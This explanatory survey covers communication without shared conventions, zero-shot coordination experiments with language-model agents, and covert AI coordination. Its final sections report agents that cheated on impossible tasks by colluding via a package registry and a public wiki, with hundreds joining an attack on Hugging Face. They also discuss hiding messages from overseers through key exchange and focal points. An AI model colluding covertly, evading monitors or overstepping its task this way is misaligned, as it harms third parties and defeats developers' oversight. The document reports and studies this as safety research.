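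The user now draws protocols at random from P instead of going through every program in order. It runs each for a while and checks the result, allowing more time as the search goes on. Juba and Sudan proved that, for computational problems whose answers the user can check, this takes time at most polynomial in 1/α and in the time the server needs with the users it was built for. The user needs about 1/α draws to find a protocol that the server handles. It may also have to run each one about 1/α times longer than average, because the protocol it finds may be among the slower ones. Apart from smaller factors, an agreement of 1/100 therefore multiplies the work by about 10,000, which is a lot but far less than 2⁶⁰.

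A server with a random 60-bit password remains just as hard to use, for one of two reasons. If its designers expect users with all sorts of passwords, the server fails nearly all its intended users, and Juba and Sudan call it "narrow-minded". If they expect only users that know the password, a user that considers all passwords equally likely has an agreement of 1/2⁶⁰ with them. In both cases the designers intended this difficulty, because they chose a password to keep strangers out.

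A user that is unsure which protocols are natural can hedge by splitting its probability evenly between two theories, which at worst halves its agreement with a server that fits either one. The user only loses time by hedging, because it can check whether an attempt worked and try again. With an interstellar beacon, each additional candidate frequency lowers the chance that the two sides match.

However, the theorem does not ensure that the two sets of beliefs overlap. The user guesses `%!PS-Adobe` early because it knows about printers, and it guesses PDF early because people and printers already use that format. Juba and Sudan considered several restrictions that might seem natural to any designer, such as requiring protocols to resemble human or programming languages. They found no sign of "any universal consensus" about what is natural. Their theorem therefore still depends on shared background,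 and it quantifies how much the two sides need. Nobody can estimate α for a human sender and an unknown civilization, and if α is close to zero, the theorem guarantees very little.

Even a server that accepts many kinds of user may depend on a convention. Juba and Sudan constructed a server that can serve exponentially many kinds of user, each with its own language. Each user first describes its language, and the server then translates. But every user has to write this description in one fixed language that the server already knows. Hofstadter saw the same difficulty in a line of Japanese announcing that a message is in Japanese. Similarly, a computer quickly recognizes a USB memory stick or printer because the device sends an identifier from a list that the computer already has.

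In *Universal semantic communication*, Juba (2010) concluded that communication with no common background is too inefficient for practical systems. Besides assuming compatible beliefs, he proposed limiting the search to very simple strategies, which the user can sometimes learn efficiently from its mistakes. This also assumes something about the partner, and Juba later acknowledged that very little can be learned this way. He also noted that the compatible-beliefs approach assumes servers that work well for natural, varied populations of users on nontrivial goals, which nobody yet knew how to build.

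In the theory so far, only the user adapts. In the full version of *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) also consider two parties that each have a goal. Both succeed if each uses a strategy that is universal for its own goal and helpful for the other's. The second condition is restrictive because two parties that are both adapting may give each other nothing stable to adapt to, as when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside in the same direction. AI agents that form conventions during play also have to solve this problem.

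### Goals that forgive mistakes

Some users can achieve a goal without ever knowing that they have. An infinite goal is an endless series of sessions, such as printing a new page every day, and the user achieves it if only finitely many sessions fail. Sensing is enough for success at such goals, but Goldreich and colleagues showed that it isn't always necessary.

In their example, slightly adapted, the environment gives the user a page at the start of each session. The printer must print that page before the user ends the session, and it may print sheets of nonsense as well. In session i, the user runs the first i programs on its list one after another and then ends the session. If the seventh program works with this printer whatever state the others leave it in, every session from the seventh on succeeds. The user needs no camera and never finds out which program worked.

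This works only if the goal is very forgiving. The user with the two one-bit printers also has an infinite goal, but every wrong bit counts as a failure, so without feedback it would keep failing forever with one printer or the other. Sensing is also valuable where it isn't necessary, because it can put a limit on the number of failures.

### Messages that get no reply

The sender of an interstellar message observes nothing of the receiver, so any sensing function it has can depend only on what the sender has done. Such a function can be safe and viable for a set of receivers only if there is a fixed transmission that all of them would understand. The theorem therefore gives message designers no guarantee, because it applies only if the transmission they were hoping for exists.

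Juba describes a similar problem on the internet. IP, the basic protocol for sending packets of data, never confirms that a packet has arrived or that the receiver has decoded it correctly. A device built for an old packet format could not adapt to an unknown new one, because it could not tell which of its attempts had worked. Juba's solution uses TCP, a protocol that runs on top of IP and acknowledges what arrives. The two devices also add a tag to each message, calculated from its content by a shared rule, so a wrong decoding would almost never match its tag. He also assumes that a short program can convert the old format into the new one. The devices can then communicate over a network that neither was built for, but only because they already share conventions such as TCP and the rule for calculating tags.

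A sender with no feedback could transmit the same content in many different codes, as with the forgiving printer. This would work if the receiver could understand at least one of them and the others didn't mislead it. The sender would have to decide how many codes to include, and would never know whether any of them had worked.

The reader is in a better position, because it can treat itself as the user. It can try an interpretation, check it and try another. CosmicOS gives it many sentences that should all be true if the interpretation is correct, and instructions for an experiment with cobalt-60 would let it test an interpretation against the world. A recorded message also stays the same however often the reader misreads it, and the reader can run millions of trials on its own computers without waiting for replies. But if two interpretations pass every test it can devise, it cannot ask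 for another example.

Juba and Sudan suggest a one-way message that a reader could check alone. The sender picks a short random string x and a rule f that expands it into a much longer string, f(x), which looks random to anyone who doesn't know x. The sender transmits f, then f(x), and finally a record of how it computed f(x) from x. For example, f might take 1,000 bits, x 100 bits and f(x) 10,000 bits. After the first two parts, the reader has 11,000 bits that it can't compress much. Once the last part arrives, the reader can compress the whole message, including the record, to about 1,100 bits, because it can regenerate everything from f and x.

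Noise would not suddenly become compressible in this way, and the reader could compress a simple repeating pattern from the start. Juba and Sudan regard a hard puzzle together with its solution as a sign of intelligence. The reader must still work out how the message expresses a rule, but it can check a guess by running the rule on x and comparing the result with the long string. A match confirms only that it has read the calculation correctly. It would need a separate test to confirm that a word elsewhere in the message means "hydrogen".

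## How well separately built AI systems coordinate at first meeting

Researchers can pair separately built AI agents thousands of times and count how often they succeed. An agent's self-play score is what it earns with a copy of itself or its training partner, and its cross-play score is what it earns with a separately developed agent. An agent that does well in self-play but badly in cross-play probably depends on conventions that other agents don't share.

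Many of these tests use Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each card has one of five colours and a number from 1 to 5, and the players try to play each colour in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on a limited supply of hints, each naming only a colour or a number. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention in which an agent says "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card. A partner that hadn't learned this convention would take the hint to be about blue cards.

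### Training an agent to ignore labels

Other-Play, a training method from 2020, was an early attempt to prevent such conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* explains it with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time with its training partner. With an agent from another training run, it matches about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Both agents would score higher by choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one a stranger could single out without labels.

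Other-Play leads an agent to this choice by changing what training rewards. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when the first player follows strategy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Self-play looks for the strategies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for those with the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine levers that pay 1 point. "Pull lever 4" then earns 1/9 on average, while "pull the 0.9 lever" still earns 0.9.

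In Other-Play training, each agent sees every game through its own random relabelling. For Hanabi, this means shuffling the five colours, which can be done in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). If one player's blue is the other's green, the two can't learn to use "blue" as a code for the leftmost card. Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners, and in preliminary tests they also did better with people.

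Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which designers may not have. It also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. For example, a rule that any colour hint means "play your leftmost card" treats all colours alike, so shuffling the colours doesn't change it. It also doesn't determine whether players should repeat a successful option or switch to the other, the problem that Goyal and Janssen described. Treutlein and colleagues found that both plans are optimal under Other-Play in a two-round lever game.

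### Actions that explain themselves

Some signals need no convention because only one explanation for them makes sense. Hu and colleagues call these self-explaining deviations. They are actions that at first seem to hurt the team, so a partner who trusts the player's judgment looks for a reason. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes the example from Hu and colleagues. Bob has a lever that will release either a tiger or a trampoline, but he doesn't know which. Alice stands above and can see which it is, but her only way to tell him is to jump. Jumping helps the team only if Bob then releases a trampoline.

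If Alice jumps, Bob can reason that she would not have jumped with a tiger below her, so he should pull the lever. They don't have to agree on this in advance, and nothing else Alice could do would work as well. But Bob must believe that Alice can see what is below her and that she expects him to work out why she jumped.

Ordinary training often fails to find this solution. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither can gain by changing alone. Two widely used training methods usually settled on that outcome and did not improve further. Several language models found the solution from a written description of the game, because they could evaluate both players changing at once.

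### Focal points in language models

A written description also gives language models options with meaningful names, which Other-Play deliberately does without. Aharon and colleagues tested whether models could use these names to coordinate. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. People and models answered under three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as a partner. The researchers tested more than 20 models, but their main comparison used seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They shuffled the order of the options between runs.

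The coordination index is multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score about 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The models in this table played only with others from their own family.

| Instruction | People, Amsterdam | Llama | Qwen | People, Nottingham | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
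| Match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed fairly often even when they had no reason to, and trying to match raised their agreement only a little. People's agreement started close to chance and rose much more. When Aharon and colleagues mixed models from different families, the models stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam but fell clearly behind those in Nottingham.

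Models and people answered some of the Nottingham questions differently. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, which begins a new millennium. Models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. Both years are unique by a simple rule, but a person and a model making these choices would fail to coordinate.

Other failures involved everyday culture. When people had to match on a time of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. People chose money from a list of prizes, while the models most often chose chocolate. On that question, the models scored 2.71 when trying to match and 2.80 when just picking. They sometimes chose the first option in the list, expecting another model to do the same, but this didn't help because the order had been shuffled.

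When the models were told to choose as someone from Nottingham would, their overall scores rose above those of the people there. On the question about times of the week, their score rose to 4.74 out of 5. But longer reasoning didn't reliably help. With this instruction and high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

Pooling people's answers with those GPT-oss-120B gave without the cultural instruction lowered the matching score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. People and models did better together in a bargaining game. Each player assigned discs on a board to one side or the other, and both lost points whenever they disagreed. They could cooperate by giving each disc to the nearer player, which requires no knowledge of local customs. A model paired with recorded human choices earned a joint total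 of 60.8, compared with 51.5 for two people.

### Copies that agree, and why

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a positive number. One group of people had to give any valid answer, another had to match a randomly chosen partner's answer, and a third had to avoid matching a randomly chosen partner's answer. The models answered under all three conditions. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

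| Pair | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model agree far more often than people do, even when the copies are trying to give different answers. Neither copy has to reason about its partner for this to happen, because a model that always answers "Paris" will match its copy every time.

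The first column measures how much agreement comes from habit alone, and the increase in the second column shows that most models also respond to the goal of matching. The clearest case is the number 1, which made up 5.8% of the models' answers when any number would do and 78.8% when they had to match. Two answers picked at random would both be 1 about 0.3% of the time in the first condition and 62% in the second. Instead of giving their usual answers, the models evidently chose a number that another player could single out, as many people did in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues.

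The increase may understate the effect, because only the prompts to match or differ included an instruction to think thoroughly. When the prompt to give any valid answer included the same instruction, copies agreed only 45% of the time. Results also varied widely between models. Gemma3-27B agreed with itself 92% of the time when giving any answer, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ, so it showed no sign of adjusting to the goal. One Claude 4 model agreed with itself less often when it tried to match (79% compared with 89%).

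A model can respond to the goal without reasoning about its particular partner. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that their partner was an identical copy, which raised their agreement by only 1.7 percentage points. Telling them that it was a person made no clear difference. The models' written reasoning mentioned these partners, but their answers hardly changed. This result is hard to interpret, because 1 may be the best choice whoever the partner is. The effect of the instruction to choose like someone from Nottingham is also hard to interpret. It raised the models' scores just as much when they had no partner, so it probably changed which option stood out to them rather than how well they predicted someone else.

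A better test would pair a model with a partner whose known habits differ from its own. Suppose a model usually answers "rose" when asked for a flower but learns that its partner nearly always says "tulip". The model will switch to "tulip" if it reasons about its partner instead of relying on habit.

Another approach is to scramble the labels so that shared habits can't help. Hayler and colleagues did this with five equally good levers, which each player saw in a different random order. Over ten rounds, copies of GPT-5.2 matched 7.2 times on average, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast matched 6.1 times. Two players who choose at random until they match, and then stay on that lever, would average 6.4. Players who can see each other's choices can average 8.7 by following Haller and Crawford's approach. After a miss, both choose at random among the three levers that neither has tried. If they miss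 again, both choose the one lever left untried.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues also used a game in which the wisest choice is to recognize that no convention exists. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and a wall hides it from Bob. She can do one of four things:

- end the game, for 1 point
- remove the wall, at a cost of 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal
- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost
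- leave the light off, at no cost.

Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob can either stop, which earns half a point, or guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. The two players share the score.

The light can carry exactly the information Bob needs. If both players know that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, they earn 10 points every time. The opposite code works equally well. Without an agreement, Bob reads Alice's code correctly half the time, so the average score is

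½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

Removing the wall guarantees −5 + 10 = 5 points. If Bob acts on the light and has probability p of reading it as Alice intends, signalling earns 20p − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only when p is above 75%. Two agents from the same population will match that often only if at least about 85% of the population favours the same code.

Other-Play would reach the same conclusion, because every use of the light averages zero when the animals are relabelled. The language models were less cautious, although they had been instructed to do well with separately developed partners. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote, "There is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other." It then reasoned that "on" should mean cat, because turning on the light is an action and cat is the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural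 convention. Agents that consistently follow opposite conventions lose 10 points every time, which is worse than chance.

Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently enough to coordinate with itself. Other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice of removing the wall.

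Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. In principle, this makes the light more attractive, because a copy might share the same idea of which code is natural. But the models did worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but now did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. The two smaller models also removed the wall less often.

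This game is harder for copies of a model than naming a city, because Alice and Bob have different roles. Two copies that both answer "Paris" will match. But a model that turns on the light for a cat when it plays Alice may still interpret a light as "dog" when it plays Bob, since its training doesn't necessarily link the two behaviors.

Names can also interfere with coordination. Some models wrote a program to play both roles, and these programs often matched the animals to the light by alphabetical order. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which gave the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Either rule would have worked if everyone had followed it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, while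 Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

The researchers improved the results by adding a short instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall in every game. Developers must still agree on the instruction in advance, but it doesn't specify a code and it applies to many games.

The instruction can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can risk a signal in the first round and learn from the result. If Alice keeps her code and Bob corrects his reading, they average 0 points in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Without the instruction, copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. With the instruction, both models took the safe option every round and earned 50.

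Results with newer models were mixed. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time at high reasoning effort and never at low effort. Grok 4.5 also improved with more effort, from 26% to 49%. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall only 11% of the time even at high effort, much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Agents that write and test their own strategies

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) returned to the question with stronger models and a different method. Each model had up to two hours to write a program that would play the game, instead of answering move by move. It could run the program against itself, study the results and revise it, but it had no internet access and never saw its future partners' programs. The researchers also worded the instructions differently in each run, so that programs couldn't match just because they came from identical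 prompts.

Most of the games took place in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which two players prepare dishes together. They gain 20 points for a correct dish and lose 20 for a wrong one. In several kitchens, only one player can see which recipe to make. Chirra and colleagues also used Yokai, a card game in which players learn from how their partner moves the cards.

The table compares average scores. "Separate runs" means that the two players came from different runs of the same method or model.

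| Task | Ordinary self-play, with its training partner | Ordinary self-play, separate runs | Best earlier method, separate runs | GPT-6 Astra, separate runs | Claude Fable 5.1, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen where one player can demonstrate the recipe | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Kitchen with a button that reveals the recipe | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Small kitchen where players must form a code during play | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
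| Wide kitchen where players must form a code during play | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai with nine cards | 7.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play do well with a familiar partner but fail with an unfamiliar one, often serving more wrong dishes than right ones. Programs from the newest models lose little or no performance when paired with a program from a separate run. They also worked with programs from other developers' models. Across the kitchens and the Yokai games, these mixed pairs scored higher than pairs from separate runs of the best earlier method. The strongest pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

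The kitchen with a button resembles the Cat and Dog game, because pressing the button shows the recipe directly but deducts 5 points. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the player who can see the recipe presses the button only when the cook needs the information.

When there is no button, the players have to give their signals a meaning during play. In one GPT-6 Astra program, the informed player places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook adds to the pot. The player reuses that marker for the same recipe if the ingredient is right, and tries another marker if the cook does nothing. In a Claude Fable 5.1 program, the cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the behaviour carries no signal, and compares them with what happens after each delivery. These programs search much as the laptop did with the unknown printer, but they start with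 a short list of likely codes instead of every possible program.

Some programs also respond to corrections. If the partner changes its marker while the wrong food is in the pot, the cook can infer that it misread the original marker. It then revises the code and may set the dish aside instead of serving it.

### What accounts for the difference

Better models are a large part of the explanation. GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest earlier training method in nine of ten environments, even when it had to write its program in one attempt without running it. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse, even with time to revise.

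Testing and revising also helped. Across three models and ten environments, revised programs did better with partners from separate runs than single-attempt programs did in 25 of 30 comparisons. In the small kitchen where players must form a code, revision raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 69 to 155. The models could test their programs only in self-play, so Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners and tested its program with them. This is better evidence of reasoning about a partner than two copies of a model naming the same city, because Claude Fable 5.1 prepared for partners unlike itself.

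The tasks also differed in that a Cat and Dog player gets one signal and no second chance, while a cook who serves a wrong dish can learn from it and serve others. Chirra and colleagues didn't test their agents on the Cat and Dog game, so their results don't show how the agents would play it. Their agents' instructions also warned against private conventions that succeed only when both players use the same program, which is similar to the instruction that had made the older models remove the wall every time.

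How well models coordinate at first meeting depends on the goal they are given as well as their ability. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximize self-play scores instead, the more capable models had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. More capable models are better at both inventing private conventions and avoiding them, so developers can't assume that greater capability alone will make agents coordinate with strangers.

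The models may also have known some of the games from their training data. Both Claude models the researchers questioned could name all six original kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could name none, yet its programs beat all earlier methods in those kitchens. In two kitchens the researchers invented, its programs scored 66 and 77 when paired across separate runs, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play. Memorized solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results. But all these models learned from human writing, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge may have helped separately written programs work together.

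### Hanabi and the value of written conventions

In two-player Hanabi, the new agents trailed the best earlier methods when paired with agents from separate runs of the same method. They did much better with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Chirra and colleagues then gave some models a written description of those conventions.

| Method | Score with separate runs | Score with the convention-following bot |
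|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness in training | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the written conventions | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, with the written conventions | 24.1 | 22.0 |

Adding randomness in training almost eliminates the gap between separate runs of that method, but its agents still do badly with the bot. Kinds A and B did badly with each other in the same way in the match-rate example. The written conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the bot by more than 5 points, to just under the 21.1 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

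The combined method in the last row trains a neural network in self-play while encouraging it to make the same moves as the program. The network learns the conventions the program uses and trains on far more games than a model could study in two hours.

Hanabi also tests self-explaining deviations through a move called the finesse. One player gives a hint about a card that can't be played yet. The next player works out that they must be holding the missing card and plays it unseen. The player who received the hint can then play theirs. In principle, clever players could discover this during a game. In three-player games without the written conventions, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of the situations that allowed a finesse, and never completed one. With the conventions, they gave the hint 43% of the time and completed the move 32% of the time.

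## Whether AI models could coordinate covertly without prior agreement

In the kitchen and card-game experiments, researchers wanted the agents to coordinate. Developers also worry that agents will coordinate against instructions without anyone noticing, for example when one copy of a model checks code that another copy wrote. Such agents have to communicate with each other without letting an overseer understand them, whether the overseer is a person, a program or another AI model.

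### Secrecy against universal readability

If any capable reasoner can read a signal, an equally capable overseer can read it too. When a receiver works out a message using only the message itself, public facts and general reasoning, an overseer who sees the same message can repeat every step. Secrecy therefore requires something that the partners share and the overseer lacks. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a key, a convention and a private instruction as examples. Partners usually get these from an earlier arrangement, which agents without prior agreement don't have.

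Copies of one model share their weights, but that alone gives them no advantage over the developer, who also has the weights and can run another copy. Suppose X, Y and Z in the earlier match-rate example are three ways of encoding a message, and every copy picks X 80% of the time and Y and Z 10% each. A partner then picks the sender's code 66% of the time, and so does a copy that the developer runs. If the developer runs ten copies, the chance that at least one picks the sender's code is about 93%, though the developer would still have to recognize which reading was right.

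This argument assumes that the overseer sees the messages, reasons as well as the agents do, and actually looks. Thousands of agents can produce more text than anyone reads, so they may go unnoticed even if they have no secret.

Cryptography seems to offer a way around the argument, because it lets two strangers who share no secret create one while an eavesdropper records everything they send. Each picks a random number, keeps it private, and sends the result of using it in a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. Each then combines their own number with the result the other sent, and both arrive at the same secret. The eavesdropper has seen both results but neither random number, and being clever isn't enough to work them out.

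Two AI models that have agreed on nothing in advance must still follow the same procedure to establish a shared secret. They must choose the same calculation, the same starting values and the same way of writing numbers as text, and one must recognize that the other has begun. They could do this only through focal points, the choices each expects the other to make, and an overseer can look for those too. An overseer who finds the procedure can also pose as each model's partner and establish a separate secret with each. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) describes a hidden key exchange that needs no existing system for distributing public keys, but the exchange does not protect against impostors. The developer also controls the computers that hold the models' private random numbers and may be recording those numbers, which could expose the secret.

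### The message boards of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents could find each other and cooperate against their developer's intentions. In both cases, the agents left readable text where nobody was watching closely enough.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident involving a package registry, a store of software that OpenAI's agents could download. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills in which an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all used the same registry. Agents with impossible tasks searched it for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents and realized they could leave messages there.

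One agent started the main message board late on 8 July with this request for help:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

PHASEONE is the program the agent had to attack, and ARV010841 is the flaw it had to use. "No consumer" means the program discarded the flaw's output, which made the task impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

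The founder of the main board did not know that some agents had started another board on the same registry a few hours earlier. A shared registry is evidently easy for such agents to find. But these agents already had much in common, since about 95% of them ran on one internal research model and, as one researcher noted, training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Later arrivals could also see the existing messages, so they didn't have to predict where others would go.

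The agents soon developed conventions, such as starting each message with "zz" and using set words for questions and answers. Like the key exchange, the board let its users communicate without verifying who they were. Some agents impersonated others, so agents eventually began to sign their messages cryptographically.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate contain just over 90% of what the agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July. That was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. An overseer that reasons as well as the agents is useful only if it reports honestly. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they couldn't rule that out.

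The other incident, mentioned earlier as an example of agents that share a developer, took place on a German wiki for programmers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents began posting links there on 24 May and that a human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents were taking a timed test that required them to look up statistics, and those further along left questions and answers for the others. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters had revealed it, and described it as a case of misalignment.

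The number of agents is uncertain because they could change their usernames at will. The wiki's archive contains 3,103 names, but *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) estimates that these came from about 900 test runs (plausible range 800 to 1,400). Lütje also found that, among 510 groups whose progress left a trace, those that coordinated more did not reliably get further. The traces are incomplete and don't show whether answers were correct, so they can't establish whether coordination helped.

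### How the agents found the wiki, and each other on it

How the agents came to the same wiki is a separate question from how they met there. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) still described the route to the wiki as unknown in November. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training, so that later agents started out knowing where to go, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The agents' first request in the operator's log is to the full address of the wiki's editing program, with no earlier search. Lütje considers this consistent with someone or something having supplied the address. But the log covers only that program, so it can't show what the agents did before they arrived.

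The convergence is more surprising if each agent worked out the address separately, because the agents would then have found a focal point among a huge number of websites. If training or an earlier message supplied the address, they shared information that most capable reasoners would lack.

It is also unclear how many other places the agents tried. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried "a variety of venues". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were small, and many had not been independently confirmed. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) adds that the published accounts don't rule out another available channel. Anyone who looks only at the busiest site may overestimate how well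 the agents chose the same place, because sites that attracted a single agent contain little evidence of the attempt.

The evidence about how agents met within the wiki is better. Several agents proposed schemes for naming pages, but most others ignored them. The most successful proposal led to seven pages, which 21 usernames used. Lütje contrasts this with six pages that attracted 115 usernames, whose names all began with "Sector61State5", a pattern nobody had proposed. Agents could build such names from words in their own task, such as the data source, the topic and the round. One evening, three agents separately created pages whose names began this way but ended differently.

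The shared task provided a focal point, but the people who wrote the task also knew its words, so they could have constructed the same page names if they had thought to look.

Agents also copied what they saw. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reconstructed what each newcomer could have seen before it wrote. A newcomer had about a one in five chance of choosing a page that held a fifth of the last 100 edits. If 20% of recent usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of new ones did too. When the wording on a page conflicted with recent wording elsewhere on the wiki, newcomers followed the page 72% of the time.

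In a simulation, newcomers created a page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 edits. The simulation reproduced the actual pattern of a few crowded pages and many nearly empty ones, although its agents had no goals and did not reason about each other. The record doesn't show what the real agents read, so copying can only be inferred from what was visible. Still, a crowd on one page is weak evidence that each agent chose it by reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues also point out that such a population is easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the pattern for later arrivals. An overseer could do this as easily as an agent.

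### A quiz with a hidden meeting place

Tan and colleagues built a small version of the wiki problem in which agents can meet only by making the same choice. Several copies of a model take a four-question quiz about the share of workers in construction jobs in different US states. The researchers made up the answers, so no copy can know them from training. Each copy has private notes that answer two of the questions, so half the copies know any given answer.

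In each round, a copy may add text to one page of a shared wiki and then read one page. It has to type a page's exact title, because the wiki has no search function or list of pages. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and they don't mention that the other players are copies of the same model. The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies get right after reading them on a page that another copy wrote.

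Averaged over five models, the rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Larger groups do better because a reader needs only one copy to have posted the answer under the right title. If each copy that knows the answer has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one such copy, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. Actual rates rise more slowly, partly because some readers look under titles that no copy of their model tends to use.

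The titles two of the models chose show why copies of one model can coordinate. Each title in the table follows the name of a state.

| Title | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| construction occupation share | 51.3% | 0% |
| construction share | 12.3% | 0% |
| Construction Share | 11.6% | 23.6% |
| Construction Employment Share | 3.5% | 76.4% |
| Ten other titles | 21.4% | 0% |

The match rate is 0.30 for two Qwen copies, 0.64 for two Gemma copies, and about 0.054 for one of each (0.116 × 0.236 + 0.035 × 0.764). In mixed groups, copies therefore found answers mostly on pages written by their own model, as if each model were playing in a smaller group of its own. All eleven mixtures of the two models colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups.

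By the same figures, an overseer who runs a single copy of Gemma will probably find the title Gemma picks most often on the first try, while one who relies on Qwen will usually guess wrong. The copies coordinated without prior agreement, but their choice was not hidden from anyone who could run the same model.

For groups of up to 16 copies, the researchers could predict the collusion rate from how copies behaved in pairs, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. Most larger groups colluded more than predicted. One reason was that the copies could see what many others had already done. In groups of 64, Gemma copies that had just read a page with 16 to 31 notes posted their own answer 38% of the time, compared with 68% after a page with 32 to 63 notes. When the researchers gave pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, their posting rate rose from 20% to 63%.

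Precedent affected Qwen3-8B copies differently. In pairs, 72 copies found only their own note on the page, and 23 of them stopped using the wiki and guessed in later rounds. None of the 28 copies that saw another copy's note did so.

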